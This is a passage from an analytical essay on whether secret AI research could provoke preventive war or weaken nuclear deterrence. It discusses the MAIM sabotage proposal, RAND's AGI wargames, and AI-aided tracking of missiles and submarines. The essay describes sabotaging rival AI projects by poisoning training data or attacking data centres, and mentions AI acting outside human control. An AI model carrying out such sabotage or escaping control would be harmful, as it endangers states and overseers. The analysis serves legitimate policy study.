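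0.2*q* + 0.5(1 − *q*) = 0.5 − 0.3*q*,

which is less than 0.4 when *q* is above one third. If the true chance is 10%, waiting is really worth 0.47 and a war would be a bad mistake. But a state that puts the chance at 40% thinks waiting is worth only 0.38, so it attacks a programme that would probably have failed.

In general, attacking looks better when

*q* > (cost of war) ÷ (loss if the rival succeeds).

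A programme can therefore provoke a war only if its success would hurt the rival more than the war would. Suppose a better autopilot for fighter aircraft would reduce the rival's share from 0.5 to 0.48. Even if the autopilot is certain to work, it makes no sense for the rival to start a war in which it would lose 0.1 to avoid losing 0.02. This probably excludes most of DARPA's work, and leaves only research that a rival thinks could change the whole balance of power.

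The example also shows that a small promise would be enough to prevent an attack if it were reliable. If the state puts the chance of success at 40%, it will not attack as long as it can count on keeping a little over 0.25 afterwards. The rival would gladly agree to that to avoid a war, but nothing makes it keep the agreement.

The example leaves out a great deal. An attack might fail to end the programme. If it had only an even chance of success, did the state the same harm either way, and left the danger unchanged when it failed, the state would need to put *q* above two thirds to justify attacking. An attack might also bring nuclear retaliation, or delay the research by only a year or two, after which the state would face the same choice again. The state has other options, such as spying, inspections or a programme of its own. Its rival may foresee the attack and hide the work better,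 or strike first. A single figure for *q* also doesn't show how unsure a government may be of its estimate.

### Iraq and the wrong estimate

In Fearon's argument, changes in power simply happen. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, study changes that a state chooses to cause by investing in weapons. They find that if the rival can see the investment perfectly, there is no war, because the rival's threat to attack deters the state from investing. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to finish the weapon in secret, before the rival can stop it. The rival knows this, and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is building a weapon.

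Debs and Monteiro's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003. Their *What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013) argues that Washington's main motive was to stop a suspected nuclear weapons programme. A nuclear-armed Saddam Hussein would have been safe from American attack, while the Gulf War of 1991 suggested that the United States could easily defeat a non-nuclear Iraq. The attacks of September 2001 then made a nuclear-armed Iraq look much more dangerous, because officials feared that it might give a bomb to terrorists.

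Debs and Monteiro connect the decision with the "one percent doctrine" attributed to Vice President Dick Cheney, which treated a very harmful but unlikely event as if it were certain. By the formula above, a 1% chance of such an event justifies a war only if the event would do more than 100 times as much harm as the war.

Saddam agreed in September 2002 to let United Nations inspectors return, but their findings were ambiguous, and Washington wanted proof that Iraq had disarmed. After the invasion it became clear that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction and no consistent programme to build them. Saddam had never fully admitted this, perhaps because he wanted Iran, Israel and his opponents at home to remain unsure whether he had such weapons.

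North Korea did have a nuclear weapons programme, but the United States did not invade. Debs and Monteiro explain that North Korea could have done terrible damage with conventional weapons, which would have made a war far more destructive. A North Korean bomb would also have changed less, since the United States already had few military options there.

The political scientist David Lake disagrees with Debs and Monteiro about Iraq. He argues that the American government failed to get good information about what the war would cost and ignored evidence that the weapons programmes had ended. Both explanations can be right, since Debs and Monteiro show why a high estimate could lead to war and Lake helps to explain why the estimate was so high. Friedman observes in *War and Chance* that the most important judgements in international politics also tend to be the most subjective.

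Secret research aimed at surprise does not fit Debs and Monteiro's peaceful case well, because a rival knows that DARPA is seeking surprises but not how much progress it has made.

### Wonder weapons and a new Manhattan Project

In March 2025 Jim Mitre, who directs research on global risks at RAND, told a Senate subcommittee that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could suddenly produce a "wonder weapon". Mitre's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), which counts this as one of the five, gives the example of an AI so good at finding flaws in an enemy's computer defences that one cyberattack would leave the enemy unable to launch one in return. The other four problems are broader shifts in national power, help for amateurs who want to build dangerous weapons, AI that acts outside human control, and instability caused by the race to develop AGI.

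Mitre warned that what governments believe about AGI could matter as much as what it can do. In the example, a state attacks because of its own *q*, whatever the true figure is. But Mitre also noted that, in past military innovations, adopting a technology well has usually mattered more than inventing it first. If AGI follows that pattern, a rival would lose ground over years and have time to respond without going to war.

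A government could create this fear deliberately. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb in secret during a war, out of reach of German bombers, whereas a modern version would begin with a public announcement in peacetime and face a rival with nuclear missiles. China would learn from the announcement that American leaders thought AGI could be decisive and intended to get it first. Supporters reply that a lead would give the United States time to make AI safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* objects that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who made a well-known version of this argument, assumes that China would let the United States get that far without starting a preventive war.

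Washington could promise not to use AGI against China's government, but the promise would face a severe form of Fearon's problem. *Demonstrating Restraint* gives two reasons. Penalties for breaking the promise, such as a loss of money or reputation, would hurt the United States today but might be trivial once AGI had made it enormously rich and powerful. And one president's promise is weak evidence of what the next will do, while great power may change even the president who made it.

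The same paper points out that China's leaders need not be fully reassured. They would have to believe that AI can give one country a decisive advantage, that the United States is about to get it, and that Washington would use it to threaten China's survival. If they put each of these at 75%, given the ones before, the chance of all three is about 42%; at 50% each, it is 12.5%. Modest doubts could therefore keep their overall estimate below the one-third limit in the example.

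Private research can also cause alarm. *Demonstrating Restraint* cites a study which found that Chinese military researchers regarded Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. A company's breakthrough might therefore frighten Beijing as much as a DARPA breakthrough would, even if the Pentagon was not involved.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) contains the best-known proposal for this problem, which is meant to turn the threat of preventive action into a source of stability. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, arguing that satellites would easily spot its data centre and that China would not wait for the result.

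Hendrycks and colleagues start from the position of the country that is behind. Its rival could build superintelligence and lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and possibly dominate everyone else. Either way, the country that is behind has good reason to stop the project, and Hendrycks and colleagues think it could do so fairly easily. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War. In this standoff, any country that tries to dominate through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds.

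The methods escalate, starting with spies who would read the developers' messages to learn what to target. Hackers or bribed employees could then quietly corrupt the training data or the model, so that months of expensive training produced a disappointing AI. This resembles Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. The next step would be an open cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply, followed by missile strikes and finally wider hostilities. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, burying a data centre would not help much, because construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, and hackers and disloyal staff could still sabotage it.

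Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's project before it is finished, rather than to punish an attack afterwards as in nuclear deterrence. Carrying out the threat is therefore a preventive attack. The strategy relies on the peaceful case in Debs and Monteiro's result, where the threat works because states can see what their rivals are building. If they cannot, the same threat may lead to attacks on harmless projects.

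Detecting a project may be easier than recognising its purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues say that at most companies a spy would need only one undiscovered flaw in the messaging program Slack or the iPhone. IAPS also expects China to follow American projects closely, since American security is probably too weak to prevent it. But it says many influential people in China doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, so they could watch an American project for years without recognising it as a bid for dominance.

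They could also make the opposite mistake. Suppose one large AI project in 20 is a real bid that would succeed, and that a certain warning sign appears in 80% of real bids and 20% of harmless projects. One such sign raises the chance that a project is dangerous from 5% to about 17%. A second, independent sign raises it to about 46%. That is above the one-third limit, although the project is still more likely to be harmless. Hendrycks and colleagues want to reduce such errors through inspections, possibly by AI systems that examine a site and report only whether it is following the rules. They admit that this is speculative.

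Sabotage is also hard to trace, because training a large model often goes wrong for ordinary reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage, since it gives a saboteur cover and limits the diplomatic damage. But if the developers think they have a software bug, they will fix it and try again, and nobody will be deterred. They may also mistake a real bug for an attack, or blame the wrong country. In the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller of RAND points out that covert attacks make it hard for the victim to deter sabotage by threatening to retaliate.

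It is less clear which projects would justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect to lose its project if *any* rival thinks the risk unacceptable, so the most nervous rival determines how far a project can go. If three rivals each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to attack, the chance that at least one does so is about 27%. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI that takes over the work of improving AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that an early stage of this may have begun, since AI agents now do much of the engineering. No government is publicly known to have sabotaged a rival's training in response. Either governments will tolerate more progress than this before they attack, and have not announced how much, or they are less willing to act than the strategy assumes.

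One answer is to write the limits into a treaty. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explicitly allows "Protective Actions" against a state trying to build superintelligence, with narrow airstrikes as a last resort. The paper argues that stating the rules makes the threat both clearer and harder to misuse. Stated rules would help with honest misunderstandings, but states would still have to agree on whether a particular project had broken them.

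The most serious objection is that sabotage could escalate into war. Hendrycks and colleagues do not advocate attacks, and they call strikes on data centres "likely unnecessary". They want rivals to discuss the escalation ladder in advance, develop better cyberattacks so that nobody needs missiles, and build large data centres far from cities. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see merit in the idea, because two countries that slow each other down are not racing. But they warn that if AI projects become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missiles will be the only way left to stop them, and the standoff will become dangerously unstable.

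Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the superpowers limited missile defences in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. But every government has other good reasons to protect its AI from thieves and hackers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage of American AI, with responses such as sanctions. If that strategy succeeded, it would weaken the threat of sabotage on which MAIM depends.

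States might also carry out the sabotage instead of only threatening it, as both countries do in Root's model of the AGI race. RAND researchers have proposed less aggressive approaches. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* favours restraint, assurance and resilience over threats of preventive war, and Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja argued in a 2025 article that no state can trust a rival not to use superintelligence against it. *Demonstrating Restraint* objects that they did not consider whether a state could deliberately build such trust.

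MAIM is more convincing as a warning against an open Manhattan Project for AI than as a way to keep the peace for long. A project that large and public would be easy to find and hard to defend. But a government that wanted superintelligence badly enough would have reason to spread the work across ordinary commercial data centres. Its rivals would then be unsure what it was building, much as governments were unsure about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion.

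### The "Day After AGI" exercises

No government has yet faced this decision, so RAND simulates it in its "Day After AGI" exercises. Participants play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. Someone playing the national security adviser leads the discussion, staff present possible responses, and the group recommends what the president should do. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says it has run hundreds of simulations for policymakers, business leaders, academics and foreign partners.

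*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called "Two Moonshots", which begins with intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has crossed a threshold that amounts to AGI and asks for direct government support.

Participants first had to decide whether to believe these claims. They wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would bring a lasting first-mover advantage, and to already have a working relationship with the companies before a crisis. To speed up American progress, they often recommended investment and looser energy regulations, and some suggested giving the companies access to secret government data.

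The participants disagreed about how far to go. Those who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough to require bypassing normal government procedures. Beliefs about that advantage also affected how seriously they considered options that would help American AI but could make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about AI safety were willing to give up some of the lead for an understanding with Beijing. This fits the example above, in which a state that expects to lose more from a rival's success needs less evidence before it acts.

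Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes another game, in which teams play governments and technology companies racing to build advanced AI. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes went as far as using military force to stop whoever was ahead from deploying it. The game's developers said that this concern had grown over time.

These results are not forecasts. Participants in "Two Moonshots" played American officials, so the exercise gives no evidence of how Chinese leaders would react to an American project. The scenario's designers also chose the budget, the deadline and the company's claim. Participants knew that nobody would die if they were wrong, and six runs are too few to estimate how often a real government would make a given choice. RAND's Rich Girven describes the exercises as a way of bringing feedback into a field that is "still largely speculative".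 Other scenarios in the series include "Cyber Surprise" and "Robot Insurgency". A group that has practised one of them may at least notice which facts it needs but lacks.

### How likely is an attack?

Sceptics, including Fearon, who described the commitment problem, doubt that AI will produce the sudden change in power that a preventive attack requires. Even a brilliant idea has to go through procurement and production before it changes a military balance, as DARPA's record shows. Fearon also argues in the Perry World House collection that even AGI would not let a country safely attack a nuclear-armed rival, because the rival could hide, move or disguise enough of its weapons. If so, a nuclear power that falls behind in AI would lose influence and wealth but could still deter an invasion, so it would have much less reason to risk a war.

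Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, finds that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategists' expectations. AI may change this, though not evenly. The record so far is a problem for MAIM, which needs cyberattacks that can reliably stop a large project.

A breakthrough may also be hard to recognise. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, published in October 2026, predicts that many leaders will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction unless they have concrete evidence of it. The paper also says it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless from outside. Cyberattacks might not stop the work, and an attack on data centres could lead to nuclear war.

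Past cases give the sceptics some support. American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. When states have attacked to stop a nuclear programme, as Israel did when it bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the target country had no nuclear weapons. Even those attacks may achieve little. In 2013 Debs and Monteiro argued against a limited strike on Iran because it was very unlikely to end the nuclear programme and might cause Iran to speed it up. Israel and the United States still bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

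The best reply to the sceptics is that leaders act on what they believe. Mueller argues that fear of a disarming first strike could lead to preventive action even if such a strike were technically impossible. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and argues that a government might do so again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. AI capability is also much harder to measure than a missile arsenal, so two governments could reach opposite conclusions about who is ahead. One of them might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already broken into its systems.

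The paper's other two risks, losing the race and losing control of the AI, interact with the risk of war. Leaders who dismiss superintelligence are less likely to start a preventive war over it, but also less likely to take precautions against losing control. Leaders who take it seriously may be more likely to do both. The paper recommends that Washington avoid provoking a race that China does not yet seem to have joined. It cites the decision to let Nvidia sell some of its advanced H200 chips to China as evidence that the United States has not always acted as if it were racing either. This makes the argument less urgent than the paper's title suggests, but it also means that announcing a race could still do harm by provoking one.

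Researchers differ widely on how likely a preventive attack is. *Demonstrating Restraint* puts Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end and a RAND team including Zachary Burdette at the low end. Burdette's paper with Hiwot Demelash, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, sets out the conditions that would make such an attack more or less tempting. Nobody has the data to calculate a probability.

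Covert sabotage seems more likely than open war because it would be much less damaging to the state that attempts it. In the earlier example, suppose the state would lose 0.02 through sabotage instead of the 0.1 it would lose through war. If sabotage were sure to end the programme, it would be worth trying at any *q* above about 7%. If it had only a one-in-five chance of working, the threshold would go back up to one third. A government that is optimistic about its hackers could therefore act on quite weak evidence. If the victim discovered the sabotage, it would have to decide whether this was an isolated act or the start of something larger.

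That decision would be harder during a confrontation over something else. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its territory. An AI race would make control of Taiwan more valuable to both sides, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that the race could make a crisis there more likely to become a war. This could happen even if neither government planned a preventive attack on a data centre.

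## Could AI research weaken nuclear deterrence?

Fearon doubts that AI will lead to preventive war, because a nuclear power that fell behind in AI could still hide enough weapons to retaliate. But AI might make those weapons easier to find. It might also help shoot down the missiles that survive an attack, or stop a government from ordering their launch. Any of these would weaken second-strike capability. How much AI could weaken it depends partly on physical limits that better software does not remove.

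### Mobile missiles

Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks. Crews hide the trucks under netting, under bridges or in tunnels, and drive them from one hiding place to the next. An attacker has to find every truck, follow it, and hit it before it moves away or fires.

AI helps most with finding the launchers. In a November 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and deterrence in *Foreign Affairs* that year, said the United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of pictures for training software to recognise them. Such software could greatly reduce the area that an attacker has to search and bombard.

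The idea is decades old. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes an American project of the late 1980s that tried to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombers to attack Soviet mobile missiles. The AI of the time was not capable enough to do this.

Today's software is much better, but it still needs usable images. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, estimate that darkness and cloud leave camera satellites with a usable view of land only about 30% of the time. In 2021, four American submarine and bomber bases they checked were all visible at once for a total of 64 hours.

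Radar works at night and through cloud, but radar satellites that could follow trucks used to be expensive. Thomas MacDonald's MIT thesis, *Hide and Seek*, estimated that a working system of 50 or more satellites would cost a few hundred billion dollars. Small commercial radar satellites now cost $5 million to $10 million each. One of them covers far less ground than a large military satellite, but Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands could persistently watch the Earth's surface. A country that relies on mobile missiles can no longer assume that radar satellites are too expensive for its rivals.

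An attacker who knows exactly where a launcher is must still allow for it to drive away while the weapon is in flight. A truck-mounted launcher travelling at 30 km/h on open ground can reach any point within 5 km in ten minutes, an area of about 79 square kilometres. At 60 km/h the area is four times as large. Geist and Lohn report that covering one launcher after a ten-minute flight would take three of the US Navy's 475-kiloton warheads or five of its 100-kiloton warheads. Cruise missiles fired from nearby would need only one or two warheads per launcher, but their arrival near the border would itself cause alarm.

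Disguise adds to the attacker's problem. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a launcher that looked like an ordinary articulated lorry. Suppose an algorithm recognises 99 out of 100 such launchers, but also mistakes one in a thousand of 300,000 ordinary lorries for a launcher. The attacker would then have 399 targets, 300 of them ordinary lorries, and would need nearly 1,200 warheads to aim three at each.

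### A hundred launchers

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has the same chance of destroying each one.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | About 1 in 38,000 |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker who can destroy nine launchers out of ten is almost certain to suffer retaliation. With a 99% success rate, the attacker still faces a 63% chance that at least one launcher survives.

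The last column assumes that the launchers' fates are independent, which is unlikely if the attacker uses one algorithm to find them all. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the algorithm can see through the defender's camouflage, so that the attacker destroys each launcher with 99% probability, and a 10% chance that the camouflage works, so that the probability is only 9%. Each launcher's overall chance of destruction is still 90%, and ten still survive on average. But the chance that none survives is now about 33% instead of one in 38,000, and there is a one-in-ten chance that about 91 survive. The defender therefore has much more reason to fear losing every launcher, and the attacker has much more reason to fear retaliation from most of them.

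The attacker may not know which of these to expect. In a US Air Force experiment that Fetter and Sankaran describe, engineers trained a target-recognition program on slanting views of a single missile, then tested it on near-vertical views of several. The program's estimated success rate was 90%, but it was right only 25% of the time. An attacker who made the same mistake with the 100 launchers would expect ten to survive, when about 75 would. That result dates from 2021, and image recognition has improved since. However, a country may keep its best disguises for wartime, so nobody could be sure beforehand that an algorithm would work against them.

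Checking the results with a second program may not help much. Researchers have found that images altered to fool one program often fool others, including programs of different types. They can also produce such images without knowing how the target program works inside.

AI's effect on deterrence also depends on how much retaliation an attacker would accept. Winter-Levy says most academic experts think that even 10% of the Russian or Chinese arsenal would do so much damage that eliminating the other 90% would hardly matter. American policy has long favoured damage limitation, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. If the academics are right, AI makes little difference until an attacker is nearly certain of preventing retaliation. But a government that believes in damage limitation might find even modest improvements useful, which would give its rivals reason to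 worry about them.

### Submarines

Submarines are harder to find than trucks. Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for them, but modern nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided with one another. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites, and coordinate large numbers of uncrewed underwater vehicles.

But software cannot recover a signal that never reaches the sensor. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a shallow, fast-moving submarine raises surface waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar satellite might detect if its operators already knew where to point it. At a depth of 100 metres and a speed of 5 knots, a submarine raises no detectable waves. Most underwater vehicles also cannot stay out for long or send covert messages very far.

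The defender can also interfere, for instance by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. The attacker has to find every real submarine, because a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads, by Winter-Levy's figure. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

### Missile defence

Missile defences could use AI to predict missiles' paths faster and to tell warheads from decoys. AI might also help engineers design lighter and cheaper interceptors.

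Even so, an interceptor has to be close enough to reach its target in time. This is especially hard for interceptors in orbit, which are supposed to hit a missile while its engines are still burning. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) finds that the length of this burn largely determines how many interceptors a country needs. Its estimates range from several thousand to tens of thousands, at an initial cost of tens to hundreds of billions of dollars. The satellites would eventually fall out of orbit and need replacing.

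Telling warheads from decoys requires realistic data about the decoys, and a rival can hide its best ones or stage misleading missile tests. Even an accident can confuse a defence. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi missiles broke up as they came down, and the debris confused the American Patriot system. Engineers had to make 11 changes to its software before it could handle the debris, and they would not have time to do that in a nuclear war.

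A defence that could not stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles left after a first strike. If an attacker destroys each of the 100 launchers with 90% probability and intercepts each surviving missile with 90% probability, each launcher has a 1% chance of getting a missile through. The chance that no missile gets through is again 37%. Decoys would make a 90% interception rate hard to achieve, but a government that sees a rival improving both its sensors and its defences has to consider their combined effect.

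### Command and warning systems

An attacker might also try to stop the order to retaliate from reaching nuclear forces. The American network for commanding nuclear weapons has more than 150 parts, including warning satellites, radars, command centres and radio links. Winter-Levy thinks cyberattack is the most plausible way for AI to threaten such a network, and the hardest to assess.

Some parts of a nuclear deterrent cannot be disabled by any software. A command bunker 700 metres underground can survive a direct nuclear hit, so locating it more precisely would not help an attacker destroy it. Governments also use separate networks with different software, and some equipment that is not digital. An attacker cannot test a cyberweapon on the real network without risking discovery, and the victim might mistake the test for the start of a nuclear war. A cyberattack might therefore only delay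 retaliation, although a delay would give the attacker more time to hunt for submarines and launchers.

Forces may also retaliate after losing contact with their government. Each British missile submarine carries a letter from the prime minister, which may contain orders to launch. The commander opens it only after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country.

New technology can also make these systems safer. The United States now relies on a few large satellites for warning and communication. Fetter and Sankaran suggest replacing them or backing them up with large groups of small ones. In a constellation of 30,000, about two dozen would be high above the horizon from any point on Earth, and new launches could replace losses.

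A more immediate danger is that an attacker might damage these systems while fighting a conventional war. The Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* warns that the American way of fighting makes attacks on an enemy's nuclear command systems more likely, even if Washington wants to prevent escalation. It adds that several nuclear states now depend more heavily on these systems, so it might take less damage to push them to escalate.

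### Is it getting harder to protect nuclear weapons?

The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press think AI research could weaken nuclear deterrence. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), they estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened missile silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance three decades later. If warheads fail independently, firing two at a silo would have raised the chance of destroying it to about 17% in 1985 and 99% three decades later. An attack on 200 silos with two of the newer warheads each would therefore leave about two silos intact.

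That improvement came from accuracy rather than AI. But Lieber and Press argue that better sensors and data processing are now making hidden weapons easier to find too. In 1991 the American-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles, and the United States has since acquired better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors. They also note that the US Navy trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol during parts of the Cold War. They conclude that further cuts in nuclear weapons could be dangerous, because an attacker would have fewer targets to destroy. They expect the strongest countries to keep their forces safe and weaker ones to struggle to do so.

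Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, reply that Lieber and Press gave no technically valid reason to think American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, objects that studies of mobile missiles tend to assume their owners will operate them badly. In MacDonald's model, simple changes in how crews operate are enough to keep the missiles safe today. Crews can move in short bursts at night or under cloud, and armies can put nets over roads and build dummy launchers, all without AI as good as the attacker's.

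Some of these precautions are already in use. *Discretion Assured* (Withington, 2022) describes electronic warfare systems that protect Russia's mobile missiles. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) thought the survival of China's DF-31 missiles was not guaranteed, given the huge American arsenal, but doubted that a proposed American radar system could track them persistently.

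AI can also help with hiding. For example, it could generate hundreds of false radio transmissions for every real one. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* reports Edward Geist's view that AI may turn out to be a "fog of war machine", better at deceiving an enemy than at finding one.

Countermeasures protect only the forces that are using them. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, also by Pimpale, adds that such a strike would be easiest on an ordinary day in peacetime, when most launchers would be in their garrisons, most submarines in port and most bombers at their usual airfields. The attacker would only have to find a few submarines at sea and hit everything else before the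 other side could respond.

That weakens the case for countermeasures, but a leader would have little reason to start a nuclear war on an ordinary day. Lalwani also doubts that a president would trust an AI system to locate all of China's nuclear weapons, since nobody could test whether it had found them all. The motive to attack would be stronger in a crisis, but the weapons would normally disperse then, so the most dangerous moment may come just before they do. Fetter and Sankaran warn that satellites able to spot preparations for dispersal could tempt an attacker to strike before the launchers and submarines leave.

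The evidence so far suggests that Russia and China can keep their nuclear forces hidden, provided that they take precautions and AI does not advance too quickly for them to adapt. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid progress could change this. Countries with small arsenals and little territory in which to move them are at greater risk.

### Capabilities that a rival only suspects

Geist and Lohn argue that a system for tracking missiles can be destabilising even if it does not work, as long as a rival believes that it might. They based their paper on three workshops in 2017 with experts on AI and nuclear security. The experts disagreed about whether AI could ever track a whole missile force, but some pointed out that an attempt could frighten the other side either way.

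The launcher example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the attacker can destroy each launcher with 90% probability, so the chance of destroying all 100 is negligible. The defender does not know this, and thinks there is a one in ten chance that secret research has raised the figure to 99.9%. The defender therefore puts the chance of losing every launcher in an attack at about 9%. In Schelling's terms, the defender thinks the reward for striking first has gone up, although only its own estimate has changed.

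AI is especially likely to cause this kind of doubt. Other countries would see a new fleet of satellites or a field of interceptors and have time to respond. But as Winter-Levy points out, they might not notice if the United States became much better at analysing intelligence it already collects. For the same reason, the United States cannot prove that it has made no such breakthrough.

A belief that AI is easy to fool can make an attack less likely or more likely. A government confident that it can fool its rival's tracking software may feel safe enough to wait in a crisis, but one that thinks it can fool its rival's warning software may be tempted to attack.

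### Slow weapons and fast research

Suspicion would matter less if countries could quickly repair any weakness they discovered. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, argue that they often can't. The three wrote the paper at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. Even modest changes to a warhead typically take a decade. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the navy plans to use the class until late in the century. Planners could accept such delays as long as science advanced at a fairly predictable pace.

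Generous and colleagues think AI has ended that. One AI project identified nearly 400,000 new stable materials, which would have taken more than a century at the previous rate. In their cost comparison, a team of half a dozen specialists might spend a million dollars on one promising but unlikely approach to breaking a code, while AI agents can generate and test a thousand approaches for a few hundred dollars. Nearly all of these will fail, but that hardly matters if checking them is cheap. They see the search for new ways to identify undersea vehicles as the same kind of problem.

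Secrecy can prolong the period in which a defender's submarines are exposed. Suppose, hypothetically, that a rival discovers a new way to track submarines and needs five years to build the sensors, while the defender needs ten years to modify its submarines. If the defender learns of the discovery at once, its submarines are exposed for five years. If it learns only when the sensors start working, they are exposed for ten.

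This worst case assumes that the defender has no quick remedy, but submarines might be able to go deeper or slower, and decoys take much less than ten years to build. The timing problem is more serious for software, because an attacker could start using a new cyberweapon or image-analysis program almost immediately. In November 2025, Generous and colleagues knew of no AI breakthrough that had undermined American military superiority, though they noted that other countries would try to keep such a breakthrough secret.

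They doubt that modifying existing weapons will be enough. They suggest preparing many different ways to retaliate, including some that the United States has developed but never deployed, so that a rival would be unlikely to defeat them all with one discovery. They admit that this could start a destabilising arms race. The rival would also be uncertain about a new set of American weapons.

### How threatened states respond

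A government that fears for its deterrent can build more weapons, prepare to fire them sooner, or let more people fire them. Governments have done all three, but no example is clearly a response to AI research alone. The best-documented examples are Russian reactions to American weapons accuracy, surveillance and missile defence in general.

Building more launchers helps if each one's survival is independent of the others'. If an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each launcher, increasing their number from 100 to 200 reduces the chance that none survives from 37% to 13%. Extra launchers help much less if one algorithm can find them all, because the second hundred will probably be lost along with the first.

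More warheads can also make a crisis more dangerous, depending on where a country puts them. If a missile in a silo carries ten warheads, an attacker can destroy all ten with one or two of its own, so the missile's owner has a strong reason to fire it early. Russia once planned to abandon large missiles of this kind and rely on mobile ones, but it has since developed a new one, the Sarmat. Geist and Lohn connect this with Russian fears that the mobile missiles are no longer safe. China has also expanded its arsenal, without explaining why. The Pentagon estimated China's stockpile at a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 in 2024.

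A country can also plan to launch its missiles on warning, before the attacking warheads arrive. This protects missiles that could not survive an attack, but leaders may have only minutes to decide, and a false alarm could start a war. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack. In Schelling's model, launch on warning raises *P*, the chance that one side will attack by mistake, and so gives the other side more reason to strike first. Geist and Lohn say Russia's reliance on the Sarmat amounts to a policy of launch on warning, since the missile's silo, on its own, would be unlikely to survive an attack. AI could reduce the danger of a mistaken launch by making warning systems more reliable.

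Delegating launch authority protects against an attack on a country's leaders. Near the end of the Cold War, the Soviet Union reportedly considered a system that would launch its surviving missiles automatically if it lost contact with the leadership. It chose a version of Perimetr that would pass the authority to commanders in the field instead. An enemy then gains less by killing the leaders, but more people can start a nuclear war. A commander who hears nothing from the capital also has to work out whether the cause is a nuclear strike, a cyberattack or a broken cable.

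## How do unknown AI capabilities affect decisions in a crisis?

Secret research is most dangerous when two nuclear powers are already close to war, because their leaders then have little time to find out what capabilities they face. A government may use a hidden capability partway through the crisis, a new system may fail in its first real use, or leaders may have to choose a response without knowing what the rival's AI can do. Modern AI is not publicly known to have decided the course of any nuclear crisis, so the evidence comes from wargames, older accidents and simulations in which AI models play the leaders.

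### Hidden weapons in mid-crisis

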